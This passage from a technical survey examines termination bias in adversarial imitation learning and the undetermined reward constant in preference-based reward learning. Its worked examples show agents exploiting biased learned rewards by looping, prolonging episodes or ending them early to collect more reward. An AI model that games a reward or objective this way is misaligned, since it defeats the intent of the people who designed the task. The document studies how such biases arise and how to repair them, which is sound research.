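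Dsouza tried something similar with the opposite sign, in grid worlds and simple 3D mazes that the agent saw only as images. She removed the expert data from the discriminator's training and used log D as the reward. The discriminator then gave every image the same negative reward, so the agent could limit its total penalty only by ending the episode. It learned the tasks quickly, while a version of GAIL that did use the demonstrations failed. Dsouza suspects that trying to match the expert interfered with the simpler signal. When she added lava as a second way to end the episode, the agent without demonstrations failed too.

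Her evidence is more mixed than these results suggest. She ran only three repetitions per task. When she replaced the network with constant rewards, the agents did not learn, although in theory any negative constant should have worked. She suggests insufficient tuning, the discount factor and the difficulty of learning from images as possible reasons. She also found that survival tasks, including Hopper, were less sensitive to the trick, which does not fit well with the earlier experiment. A constant reward of the right sign is evidently not always enough for an agent to learn from, and its effect has to be measured on each task.

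### Where the fault lies

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of reward bias. Jena and colleagues call it a fundamental problem of GAIL that stems from its choice of reward functions. According to a 2018 blog post, *Fujimoto et al., 2018 and Kostrikov et al., 2018*, a reviewer of the Kostrikov paper thought the algorithms were sound and the programmers had implemented the tasks incorrectly. Kostrikov and colleagues seem to have moved some way towards the reviewer's view. One version of their abstract attributes the bias to the reward functions, whereas the abstract published in 2019 attributes it to the way standard environments handle absorbing states.

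The reviewer has a good case on the theory. Ho and Ermon derive GAIL for tasks that never end. There, the discriminator scores the absorbing state like any other, so the reward does not drop to zero at the goal. The bias arises only when an implementation ends the episode at the goal.

Ho and Ermon's test tasks came from a standard collection in which episodes end, as did most of the tasks that later researchers used. A user who combined the published formula with an ordinary environment therefore got the bias, and checking the formula or the environment separately would not have revealed a mistake. Kostrikov and colleagues kept the formula and added a learned reward for the absorbing state, which restores the part of the task that the program cut off when it ended the episode.

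## Repairs to the learned reward, 2018 to 2026

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) keeps the adversarial training cycle but no longer fixes the value of an ended episode at zero. It trains the discriminator on examples of the absorbing state, so the same classifier supplies the reward for having finished and the reward for every other step. Most later repairs changed the reward formula or the learning rule instead.

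### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues add one number to the description of every state. It is 0 during the episode and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0. A short routine, the *wrapper*, then edits each recorded episode before training uses it:

1. If the episode reached a terminal state, the wrapper redirects the last transition to the absorbing state.
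2. It then appends one more transition, from the absorbing state to itself.
3. If a time limit cut the episode off, the wrapper leaves it alone.

The expert's demonstrations and the agent's episodes both go through the wrapper, so the discriminator can compare how often each reaches the absorbing state. If the expert finishes the task and the agent never does, D is high in that state, which encourages the agent to finish. If the agent keeps falling over in a task where the expert stays upright, D is low there, which discourages falling.

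Write r(s_a) for the learned reward of the absorbing state. From the last real step T onwards, the return is

r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a)/(1 − γ).

The second term has the same form as the final payment that cancels a known offset, except that the algorithm learns the amount.

If an agent already copies the expert perfectly in a task where both sometimes finish, D is 0.5 everywhere, including the absorbing state, so the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.693 per step. With γ = 0.99, the return from continuing forever is 0.693/0.01 = 69.3. The return from ending now is 0.693 + 0.99 × 0.693/0.01, which is also 69.3. With log D as the reward, both returns are −69.3, so the reward's sign no longer gives the agent a reason to continue or end the episode.

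The repair also removes the profit from the loop in the two-state example, where the expert goes from 1 to 2 to the goal and the agent makes one detour back to 1. With one absorbing step added to each episode, the expert has three moves and the agent has five. An ideal discriminator gives D = 5/11 for the move from 1 to 2, and D = 5/8 for both the move to the goal and the absorbing step. The rewards are then 0.606 for the first and 0.981 for the other two, and going back still earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

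expert's path: 0.606 + 0.99 × 0.981/0.01 = 97.7

path with detour: 0.606 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.606 + 0.99³ × 0.981/0.01 = 96.4.

The detour earns an extra 0.606, slightly discounted, but it puts off an income of 0.981 per step by two steps.

DAC lets the agent's value estimates build up the final return step by step. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried computing it directly from the closed formula and found this "much less stable". They give no reason, but the formula's multiplier, γ/(1 − γ), is probably a major cause. It equals 99 at γ = 0.99. If D for the absorbing state drifts from 0.50 to 0.55 during training, the reward there rises by about 0.105, and the closed formula raises the value of every ending by 10.4 at once. Step-by-step updates apply the same change gradually, and the discriminator may drift back before they finish.

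The clearest evidence for the repair comes from the simulated robot arm that had learned nothing from 600 human demonstrations under the reward −log(1 − D). Kostrikov and colleagues gave it a second task, pushing one block next to another, and scored the arm only on whether it completed each task. With DAC, the arm learned quickly from the same noisy demonstrations.

They also ran AIRL's discriminator inside DAC, with and without the learned reward for the absorbing state. They conclude that a reward formula that can give both positive and negative values also needs the repair. The main benchmark results are weaker evidence about termination bias. DAC needed about a tenth as many environment steps as earlier methods, but much of that saving came from its different reinforcement learning algorithm, which reuses old experience.

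### One absorbing state for every ending

DAC sends every ended episode to the same absorbing state, whether the agent reached the goal or fell into lava. Jena and colleagues object that an agent may then fail to distinguish success from other endings, because so much of its expected reward comes from the absorbing state.

The lava room shows how this could happen. Suppose the goal is ten steps away, the lava is two steps away, the absorbing state gives a reward of 0.693 per step, and γ = 0.99. An agent that follows the expert to the goal, with D = 0.5 throughout, has a return of 69.3. If it walks into the lava and gets no reward from the discriminator for those two steps, its return is 0.99² × 69.3 = 67.9. The return for reaching the goal is only 2% higher, and errors in the value estimates can easily be larger than that.

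An agent that cannot yet find the goal is worse off, because it has to choose between wandering and the lava. With D = 0.05, wandering yields a reward of 0.05 per step, or about 5 in total, while the lava leads to an absorbing state worth nearly 70. The repair therefore makes this agent head for the nearest ending, whereas the original positive reward made it avoid all of them.

The discriminator lowers the absorbing state's reward when the agent reaches that state too early. An agent that dies after two steps spends a third of its recorded steps in the absorbing state, compared with one in eleven for the expert, so D for that state falls to 0.21 and its reward to 0.24. Walking into the lava is then worth about 24, still much more than wandering. This correction helps the agent match the length of the expert's episodes but not the expert's choice of ending, which can be inferred only from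 the steps before the end. A designer could give each kind of ending its own indicator and let the discriminator learn which one the expert reaches, but would have to list the kinds in advance.

Jena and colleagues also argue that DAC requires changes to the environment, which a user may not be able to make. This seems overstated, because the published wrapper edits recorded episodes and needs only information on whether each one really ended. They reasonably call it unfair to compare DAC's speed with that of algorithms that discard old experience.

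### The neutral reward

Their own, simpler repair drops the absorbing state and uses AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), which they call a *neutral* reward because it can take either sign.

Their argument starts with the positive reward. They assume a perfect discriminator that pays R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other. The expert finishes in p steps. A looping agent copies the first p − 1 steps, then alternates forever between a wrong action and an expert action that undoes it. The two agents earn the same up to that point. From there, finishing earns R once, and looping earns

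γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

Looping is at least as good as taking the final step when γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1, which holds for γ of about 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth nearly 50 times the final step.

With a neutral reward, the perfect discriminator gives a wrong action a reward of −R. The loop then earns −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), which is negative for every γ, while finishing still earns R. Ending the episode early doesn't help either, because the best way to do so is to copy the expert for p − 1 steps and then end it with a wrong action, which earns −R where the expert's last step would have earned R.

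The proof depends on each wrong action undoing exactly one step of progress. If a wrong action instead sends the agent back three steps, as a fall from a ledge might, the agent loses R once and gains it three times in each round. Without discounting, it gains a net 2R per round and can repeat the loop indefinitely. A real discriminator is less vulnerable to this than the perfect one in the proof because it compares how often the agent and the expert visit each step. A looping agent visits those three steps too often, so their reward falls. With an ideal discriminator of this kind, the average reward over the agent's own steps is negative until the agent matches the expert, so no loop can keep yielding a net gain for long.

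The proof's assumption about the early phase, that the agent can produce the expert's actions at any time, is harder to defend. An agent early in training cannot do this, so it still faces the early ending bias that Kostrikov and colleagues had described for the same formula, and in the lava room its best option is to die quickly.

Jena and colleagues tested the reward in five grid worlds. In Empty, the agent only has to reach a goal, and in DoorKey it first has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Both tasks end only at the goal. In the other three, described earlier, an episode can end the wrong way. GoToDoor has four doors, of which only the red one is correct, RedBlueDoors requires opening a red door before a blue one, and DistShift is the room with lava. The demonstrations were 1,000 episodes of about ten steps each from a trained agent. The table gives the share of test episodes in which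 the agent completed the task.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −log 0.5, no demonstrations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log 0.5, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC, their version | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
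| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The positive reward clearly failed, since its episodes ran to the time limit in every task, as the theory predicts. In the Empty task, a constant negative reward that used no demonstrations did as well as every method that worked, so a perfect score there is not evidence of imitation.

The neutral reward's lead over log D is much less certain. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes apiece. In GoToDoor, the neutral reward succeeded in 58 of 60 episodes (0.97) and log D in 56 (0.93). The gap is five episodes in RedBlueDoors and seven in DistShift. A single poor training run can produce differences of this size, and the printed "±" values measure variation among individual episodes, not among runs. Jena and colleagues write that log D fails when a task has several endings, yet it succeeded in at least 83% of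 episodes in all three such tasks.

DAC's 0.26 in GoToDoor fits their objection well, since an agent that learned to open a door but not which door would succeed about a quarter of the time. But they tested their own version of DAC, rebuilt on PPO, an *on-policy* algorithm, which learns only from episodes the current policy has just produced. The original was off-policy and trained on a store of old experience. Their version also reached only 0.83 in DoorKey, where every ending is a success and the objection cannot apply. Something else must have lowered that score, perhaps the slow or unstable learning they suspect, and it may have lowered the other scores as well.

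A discrepancy in one baseline raises further doubt. For GoToDoor with log 0.5 and no demonstrations, the text gives a success rate of 0.25 and explains that the agent goes to the nearest door, which is red one time in four. The table gives 0.38, or 23 successes in 60 episodes, which would be unlikely if the true rate were 0.25 and the expected number were 15. The text takes its figure from the training curves, so the two numbers may come from different stages of training, but the nearest-door explanation does not account for the table's figure.

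The experiment supports using the neutral reward by default for short tasks in which an untrained agent can reach the goal by chance. It does not show that the neutral reward should replace the learned absorbing state. The two can be used together, and the pseudo-code for DAC already does this by computing its rewards as log D − log(1 − D).

### Half a million trained agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the absorbing state on a far larger scale in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including the reward formula and whether to use DAC's absorbing state, and trained over 500,000 agents with random settings. They judged each choice by the 95th percentile of scores among the agents that shared it. A researcher could expect roughly that score from trying 13 random settings and keeping the best, so a formula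 does not score higher merely because someone tuned it more carefully.

Five of the ten tasks Orsini and colleagues used have episodes that can end early: Hopper, three other walking robots, and a robot hand that must turn a pen without dropping it. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas with the absorbing state switched off, but the advantage disappeared when it was switched on. They infer that much of the learning had come from the reward's bias rather than from imitating the expert. This comparison is stronger evidence than a good score for any one formula would be, because it holds the formula fixed and changes only how endings are treated.

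With the absorbing state enabled, AIRL's formula did best in every environment that had demonstrations from a trained agent, and log D was a close second. The positive formula did worse on Humanoid, the most complex of the walking robots, and on the pen task.

The positive formula did best, however, on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. Termination bias cannot explain this, because the agent's episodes in those tasks always last exactly 200 steps. The human demonstrators chose when to stop, and some of their demonstrations were longer than 200 steps, so the agent may be unable to match them exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the positive formula works better in this case because it minimises a measure of mismatch that has an upper limit, whereas the measure AIRL's formula minimises can grow without bound when the agent does something the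 expert never does. This is a conjecture based on only two tasks, but the results do mean that the least biased formula isn't necessarily the best one for human data.

In all five variable-length tasks, longer episodes go with better behaviour. The study therefore confirms that the absorbing state removes an undeserved advantage in survival tasks. It includes no task in which the agent should finish quickly and none in which an episode can end in either success or failure, so it does not help settle the dispute between DAC and the neutral reward.

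More recent results suggest that the two-signed formula alone does not reliably prevent termination bias. Chirra and colleagues compared reward formulas on simulated robots whose episodes all lasted 1,000 steps and on small arcade games whose episodes could end early. AIRL's formula was slightly better than GAIL's on the robots, but both it and log D did poorly on the games. They think this was probably because both formulas gave mostly negative rewards, which encouraged the agent to lose quickly.

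They also had a language model propose and recombine about 200 new formulas, and kept those that brought the agent's behaviour closest to the expert's. The winner is

r = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1],

where x is the logarithm of the expert's frequency for a state-action pair divided by the agent's. On the games it beat all the older formulas. Chirra and colleagues credit the way it stays between 0 and 1 and drops almost to zero for poor behaviour. At x = −2, which they associate with a nearly random policy, it pays about 0.002, while GAIL's formula pays 0.127.

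The formula makes termination bias worse, though, because it is never negative. At perfect imitation it gives a reward of 0.25 per step, for a discounted total of 25 over an endless episode with γ = 0.99. The search that found it used a version of Space Invaders, where staying alive is most of the task. A second search found the same formula in Breakout, where keeping the ball in play also helps the player. A search in a maze, where the agent should finish quickly, might have rejected it.

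### Building the ending into the learning rule

Some newer imitation methods have no separate reward to repair. They learn a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Anyone who has the Q-function can recover the reward it implies, since the reward for a step is the value before it minus the discounted value after it:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′),

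where V(s′) is the value of the next state. At a terminal state the code has to put some number in place of V(s′). Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, point out that IQ-Learn, a leading method of this kind from 2021, puts in zero. The bias therefore survives even though the method has no discriminator and no reward formula.

Their analysis makes the size of the error easy to see by showing that a common version of IQ-Learn's training objective amounts to reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards, a positive one for every step in the expert's data and a negative one for every step in the agent's. With the usual equal weighting and the simplest scale, these are +1 and −1. A step that the expert and the agent take equally often receives both, so its average reward is zero. In general the average is 2D − 1, where D is the output of an ideal discriminator, so the implied reward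 can be positive or negative but stays between −1 and +1.

Suppose a walking agent falls over, and γ = 0.99. Under IQ-Learn's rule, the fall has a target value of −1, because nothing follows it. If the agent stays up but the method recognises none of its behaviour as expert-like, it receives −1 on every step, for a discounted total of −100, so it does better by falling. The repaired method, LS-IQ, assumes that the absorbing state gives the same reward forever as the step that led to it. The state's value is then r_A/(1 − γ), where r_A is +1 in the expert's data and −1 in the agent's. The fall now has a target of −1 − 0.99 × 100 = −100, so the agent gains nothing by falling.

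This rule also partly answers the objection of Jena and colleagues, because the value of an ending depends on whose data contain it. A move into the lava occurs only in the agent's data and has a target of −100. A move to the goal has a target of +100 in the expert's data and −100 in the agent's, so its targets average zero once the agent makes the move as often as the expert does. The two endings are then 100 points apart, whereas DAC's single absorbing state left them almost equal in the earlier example.

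LS-IQ uses the closed formula that DAC had to avoid. This probably works because the rewards in the formula are constants, so the factor of 99 has no fluctuating discriminator output to magnify. LS-IQ also clips every value to the possible range, here −100 to 100.

Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the new rule on its own in a small task. A point starts in one of four squares and must reach a green area in the middle. The episode ends if the point enters a red area, which the expert never does. The agent reached the goal reliably with the new rule but not with IQ-Learn's. In tests on simulated robots, one version of IQ-Learn did badly on Hopper, Walker2d and the humanoid Atlas, which tend to fall, but not on Ant or HalfCheetah, which nearly always run for the full number of steps. They hypothesized that reward bias explains the difference.

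In the larger comparisons, LS-IQ matched or beat the other methods, but it differs from IQ-Learn in several ways. One of these changes, using fixed target values for the expert's steps, greatly improved performance on its own. It is hard to judge from those scores how much of the remaining gain comes from the handling of endings, and the small task gives better evidence of that effect. *RAPID* (2025) has since adopted LS-IQ for drones that navigate by camera at high speed, and attributes its stability partly to the treatment of absorbing states.

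### Shifting every reward below zero

The last repair deliberately adds a bias in the direction the task calls for. It is part of coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), which Watson and colleagues published in 2023. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and applies it to a large robot model.

CSIL begins with behavioural cloning and turns the cloned policy into a reward:

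r(s, a) = α[log π(a|s) − log p(a|s)].

Here π is the cloned policy, p is a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and α sets the scale. In familiar states, actions the expert would take earn a positive reward and wrong actions earn a negative one. In unfamiliar states, the cloned policy is designed to choose at random, so the two logarithms cancel and the reward is zero. The agent therefore has a reason to stay near the demonstrations and to return to them. In theory, the cloned policy is already optimal for this reward, so further training should not start by undoing what the policy learned from cloning.

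In theory, the reward is a shaped version of the true one, which should make it safe. The derivation penalizes the agent for departing from random choice, and when the agent follows the cloned policy, this penalty exactly cancels the reward at every step. The practical algorithm instead penalizes the agent for departing from the cloned policy. An agent that follows that policy therefore incurs no penalty and keeps the reward, which is positive on average, so it has an incentive to hover near the goal and keep collecting reward rather than end the episode.

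The fix is to find an upper limit for the reward and subtract it from the reward at every step, so that no step has a positive reward. Watson and colleagues derived the limit from the smallest uncertainty that the cloned policy can have. Scherer and colleagues used the largest reward in the demonstrations and clipped any result still above zero. Setting the limit too high would make the penalty per step larger than necessary.

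This is a negative step offset. It suits tasks that end only in success, such as many manipulation tasks, where a robot that drops an object can try again and stops losing reward only when it finishes. It is dangerous where an episode can end in failure. Suppose that demonstrated actions earn 0.8, unfamiliar states earn 0 and the limit is 1. After the shift, they earn −0.2 and −1. Without discounting, reaching a goal 20 steps away then earns a total of −4, while crashing after two unfamiliar steps earns −2, so the agent does better by crashing. In survival tasks, the shift encourages the agent to end episodes it should prolong.

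Someone therefore has to know what the endings mean before applying the shift, much as earlier researchers relied on knowing the task when they picked log D for mazes. The shift explicitly uses information that the ending rule reveals about the task, and the rule would still reveal it even if the learned reward were repaired perfectly.

Scherer and colleagues used the shifted reward to improve pi-0.5, a general-purpose robot model trained on large amounts of demonstration data. They froze the model, trained a much smaller policy beside it and had the robot carry out the average of the two proposed actions. The environment's success signal triggered the absorbing state. Among six simulated robot-arm tasks, the median success rate rose from 14% to 92% in threading and from 78% to 98% in preparing coffee, but only from 22% to 27% in assembling nuts. According to the abstract, success reached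 at least 90% on five of the six tasks, but the table of medians for this version shows four. A real robot arm pushed a cube along a track nearly perfectly after about 28 minutes of practice.

These rates cannot be credited to the sign shift. The closest comparison is with an agent that had the same pretraining and starting data but a different reward and a different penalty for changing its policy. It did far worse, with a median of 0% in threading when it used the same averaging of actions. But its reward was −1 per step until success, so both agents' rewards were always negative and favored finishing early. The difference in performance must therefore come from something else, most likely the detailed guidance in the learned reward or the penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point. Measuring the effect of the shift would require a run with the unshifted reward, which Scherer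 and colleagues do not report.

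## Preference comparisons and the constant they leave undetermined, 2017 to 2026

A demonstration usually runs to the end of the task, so it shows how the expert's episodes finish. A comparison between two short clips from the middle of an episode lacks that information. Even if people judge every pair correctly, their answers will fit both a reward that is positive on every step and one that is negative on every step.

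### From choices to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made learning from comparisons practical for neural networks. While an agent practises a task, people watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and pick the better clip in each pair. A network learns a reward from these comparisons, the agent trains on that reward, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips. With 700 comparisons per task, agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks.

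The link between answers and rewards is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each item has a strength p above zero, and a judge picks A over B with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). If each strength is the exponential of a score R, the probability becomes

P(A over B) = exp(R_A)/(exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R_A) gives the second form, which depends only on the difference between the scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. In reward learning, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards of its steps.

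Now add a constant c to the reward of every step. If clip A has n_A steps and clip B has n_B, the difference between their scores becomes

R_A − R_B + c(n_A − n_B).

When the clips are of equal length, the last term is zero, so every value of c predicts the same answers. Collecting more comparisons or using more careful judges therefore doesn't help determine c.

In a maze that gives −1 for every step except the last, which gives +10, adding 2 to every reward would let an agent collect more reward by delaying the end of the episode. The predicted choices between clips of equal length would not change. Comparisons of such clips also can't distinguish Freire and colleagues' two EarlyTerm test tasks, one of which gives +1 on every step and the other −1.

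Comparing segments of equal length is still common. *UBP2* (2026), a method for choosing which segments to ask about, gives both segments the same length L and sums the rewards in each as Christiano and colleagues did.

The constant is harmless when a whole trajectory gets one score and the learner only ranks trajectories. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits scores of this kind to attempts at software tasks and re-centres them after each round of fitting, because only their relative values affect the final reward. The constant causes problems when an agent adds up learned rewards over episodes of different lengths. The agent is then using the reward model as "an absolute measurement device", which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that it is not.

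### Clips of 20 and 50 steps

Clips of unequal length do constrain the constant. Adding c to the reward at every step shifts the difference in total reward between a 50-step clip and a 20-step clip by 30c, so an offset of 0.1 per step turns an even choice into a 95% preference for the longer clip.

Suppose both clips show a robot walking steadily and each step has reward x. The model then predicts that people will choose the longer clip with probability 1/(1 + exp(−30x)). Their choices now determine the sign of x. If they choose the longer clip 73% of the time, x is about +0.033, and if they choose it 27% of the time, x is about −0.033.

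This works only if people judge totals. Someone who judges the average quality of the walking sees no difference between the two clips, and the model will fit the tie with x = 0. If both clips show crawling, the same person still sees no difference, so the reward for crawling should also be zero. Yet the person prefers any clip of walking to any clip of crawling. No step reward fits all three answers, so training will produce a compromise that depends on how many comparisons of each kind the data contain.

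A designer who knows that people compare segments by average reward can use averages in the preference model. But adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises both averages by c, whatever the segments' lengths, so the constant cancels again. The model would describe the judges correctly and still leave the constant undetermined.

Experiments with simulated judges can't show in which of the two ways people judge clips, because a simulated judge follows the rule it was programmed with. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their experiments with a program that prefers the clip with the higher true total reward, and *SP3O* (2026) tests earlier methods with a simulated judge that also uses total reward.

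### Judging how far a robot got

In robotics, judges often ignore both total and average reward. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) has an AI model compare two videos of a robot attempting the same task and choose the one with better task completion. The model may declare a tie only if both attempts reach the same level of completion, so a success after 20 steps and a success after 50 should tie. A learner that assumed the judge was comparing summed rewards would infer that the 30 extra steps had a total reward of zero, when the judge simply hadn't been told to consider speed. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) says more generally that the criterion used to label the pairs defines what the model learns.

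Some robot reward models no longer derive their step rewards from comparisons. *Robometer* (2026) predicts the robot's progress and success for every frame, and a separate output compares two videos. It replaces the Bradley–Terry loss, which compares separately computed scores, with a network that takes both videos as input. The correlation between its reward and the order of the frames rose from 0.862 to 0.948, and its agreement with the correct ranking of trajectories rose from 0.325 to 0.655. One reason given is that separate scores are sensitive to calibration because only the loss connects them.

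A model that ranks whole videos well may not give good rewards for single steps. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a model trained on progress and preferences ranked the successful trajectory above the failed one in more than 90% of test pairs. When its progress estimates guided reinforcement learning on four tasks, the average area under the evaluation curve was 19.4%, compared with 36.7% for a version trained on relations between levels of progress.

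A progress estimate has a natural zero, but using it as the reward at every step would still bias the agent. At γ = 0.99, a robot that stopped at 90% progress and stayed there would collect 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 90, while one that finished on the next step would get 1. *Event2Reward* uses progress as a potential, so the robot is rewarded for changes in progress. This also limits the effect of a constant error k in the estimates. If the error applies to the last state too, it adds k(γᵀ − 1) to the return, which is at most |k| in magnitude. With progress as the reward at every step, the same error could change the return by as much as 100k.

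### How the constant gets its value

Training on clips of equal length does not directly change the constant. For each comparison, the gradient with respect to c is the prediction error multiplied by n_A − n_B, which is zero. A constant term in the network's last layer therefore keeps its initial value unless something other than the comparisons changes it. Training does change the network's other weights, which can raise or lower the whole reward as a side effect. Two training runs on the same answers can therefore end with different offsets.

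Most designers constrain the learned reward, though not always to address the undetermined constant. Knox and colleagues list three methods: a penalty on large weights, a final layer that keeps rewards between −1 and 1, and normalisation. They criticise the papers that use these methods for not discussing the assumptions about the task behind each one.

Christiano and colleagues shifted and scaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, explaining that the comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined". *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) repeats the adjustment every 100,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.05 over the stored clips. The value of 0.05 came from experiments on stable training.

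A mean of zero makes the average step in the data worth as much as having finished. How reasonable this is depends on the task and the data. In the maze with −1 per step and +10 on leaving, the mean reward over a 10-step episode is 0.1, so normalisation changes an ordinary step to −1.1. Over a 100-step episode the mean is −0.89, and an ordinary step becomes −0.11. The agent still has a reason to leave, but the penalty for each extra step is ten times smaller if the clips come from a clumsy agent. In pole-balancing with +1 on every step, subtracting the mean leaves a reward of zero on every step, so the agent has no reason to keep the pole up.

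An improving agent's steps can also become better than the average step in the old clips. Suppose they are now one standard deviation better, which at the Atari setting means +0.05 each. With γ = 0.99, finishing a task promptly is then worthwhile only if the goal brings a bonus of more than 0.05 × 0.99/0.01 = 4.95, or 99 standard deviations. Christiano and colleagues did not face this problem because they had removed variable-length episodes from their tasks.

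Episodes can also run on for reasons other than the constant. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reports that when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. The learned reward had captured only part of the game, and no choice of constant would have fixed that.

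### A landing task with negative rewards

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) chose the sign by hand and explained why. They wanted rewards that people could read, so they replaced the neural network with a decision tree of about 20 *leaves*, each of which assigns one reward to a range of situations.

The method first fits a Bradley–Terry score to each whole trajectory. It then shifts the scores so that either the lowest or the highest is zero, which makes them all non-negative or all non-positive. It divides each score by the length of its trajectory to get a value per step, and sets the reward of each leaf to the average of these values over all the steps in that leaf. The leaf rewards therefore have the same sign as the shifted scores.

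Bewley and colleagues tested the method on three simulated flying tasks, with a program in place of a human judge. Two of the tasks always last 20 steps, and for these they made the rewards positive, a choice they call arbitrary. In the third, the agent approaches a runway, and the episode ends when the aircraft passes the ideal landing position along the runway's axis, or after 25 steps if it hasn't. They made the rewards for this task negative to discourage the agent from prolonging the episode, because ending it generally meant success.

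The word "generally" is needed because the ending rule concerns only the position along the runway, so an aircraft that flies past much too high also ends the episode and its penalties. The differences between leaves have to be large enough to make a good approach worth the extra steps, and in the experiment they mostly were. The agent with the tree reward typically fell short of an agent with the true reward by 5% of the gap between the latter and a random agent, compared with 1.4% for a neural-network reward. The experiment compared kinds of reward model, so it doesn't show how much the choice of sign contributed.

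The sign has no effect on how well the initial scores reproduce the judge's preferences, or on how well the tree does so in tasks with a fixed length. Bewley and colleagues extend this to the tree in general, but in the landing task, where trajectories vary in length, the sign does affect its predictions. A tree with a single leaf predicts that the judge prefers a 10-step trajectory to a 25-step one if its reward is negative, and the reverse if its reward is positive. The negative sign is therefore a claim about what the judge wants, and comparisons between landings of different lengths could have tested it.

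### Comparing regret instead of reward

Knox and colleagues doubt that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in each. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One two-step clip shows the agent walking towards the goal, and another shows it walking away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often, but nearly everyone would prefer the first.

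They propose that people compare *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. If actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V* is the best return obtainable from a state onwards. The clip with the lower regret is more likely to win, by the same logistic formula as before. Walking towards the goal has a regret of 0. Walking away has a regret of 4, since the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

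Under the regret model, the constant affects predicted preferences even between clips of equal length, because V* depends on how many steps remain. With an offset of 0.5, each step subtracts half a point, and the regret of walking away falls from 4 to 2. The predicted share of people who choose the better clip drops from 98% to 88%. At an offset of 1, steps have no penalty and the predicted split is even, while above 1 the best policy is never to finish.

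Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine a reward with the right optimal policies, whereas comparisons based on summed reward may not. The proof assumes that judges can recognise optimal behaviour. The learner must also re-estimate V* each time it revises its reward, which is hard in a complex task.

In a test of how people choose, recruited online workers learned the scoring of a delivery game on a grid and then compared pairs of three-step clips. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, running into a sheep loses 50, and both end the episode. Most moves cost a point or two. Over 1,812 pairs, the regret model predicted the workers' answers better than summed reward did, with an error of 0.573 against 0.620, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. A more flexible model, with free weights for the start, the rewards and the end, reached 0.548. In that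 model, the prospects at the end of a clip counted almost as much as the rewards within it (0.94 to 1), and the prospects at the start about half as much. The workers, who had just studied the rules, evidently looked beyond the clip, though not quite as the regret formula requires.

The same data contain the clearest evidence that the undetermined constant matters. In the first round of questions, both clips in every pair had the same number of steps before the end. For the second round, the researchers took clips that reached an ending, moved the ending one or two steps earlier, and filled the gap with steps in the absorbing state, whose reward they fixed at zero. They suspected that pairs with endings at different steps would help reveal the penalty for each move, and worked out the theory only later.

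They then trained both models without these pairs. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible, the summed-reward model scored −12.7 and the regret model 0.999. The summed-reward agent probably wandered without finishing, since a single collision with a sheep could hardly lower the score that much. With the pairs included, the summed-reward model could also learn nearly optimal behaviour.

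Another way to compare clips of unequal length is to pad the shorter one with zero-reward steps. If a 20-step clip is padded with 30 absorbing steps and compared with an ordinary 50-step clip, adding c to the reward of every non-absorbing step shifts the difference in return by the same 30c. Knox and colleagues call this padding a stopgap. It assumes that people place no value on the time after an episode ends, but someone who expects a robot to move on to another useful job may value that time.

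Comparing whole episodes avoids part of the dispute, because the regret model and the summed-reward model predict the same answers when two episodes start in the same state, run to a terminal state and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the findings on human judgement as its reason for comparing whole trajectories by total reward, but acknowledges that this makes it harder for the learner to work out which steps deserved the credit.

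### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* finds that if people compare regret but the learner assumes they compare summed rewards, it learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for all others. An agent that uses the exact advantage as its reward still behaves optimally, but the learned version has errors, and the comparisons don't determine its additive constant, just as they don't for any other learned reward.

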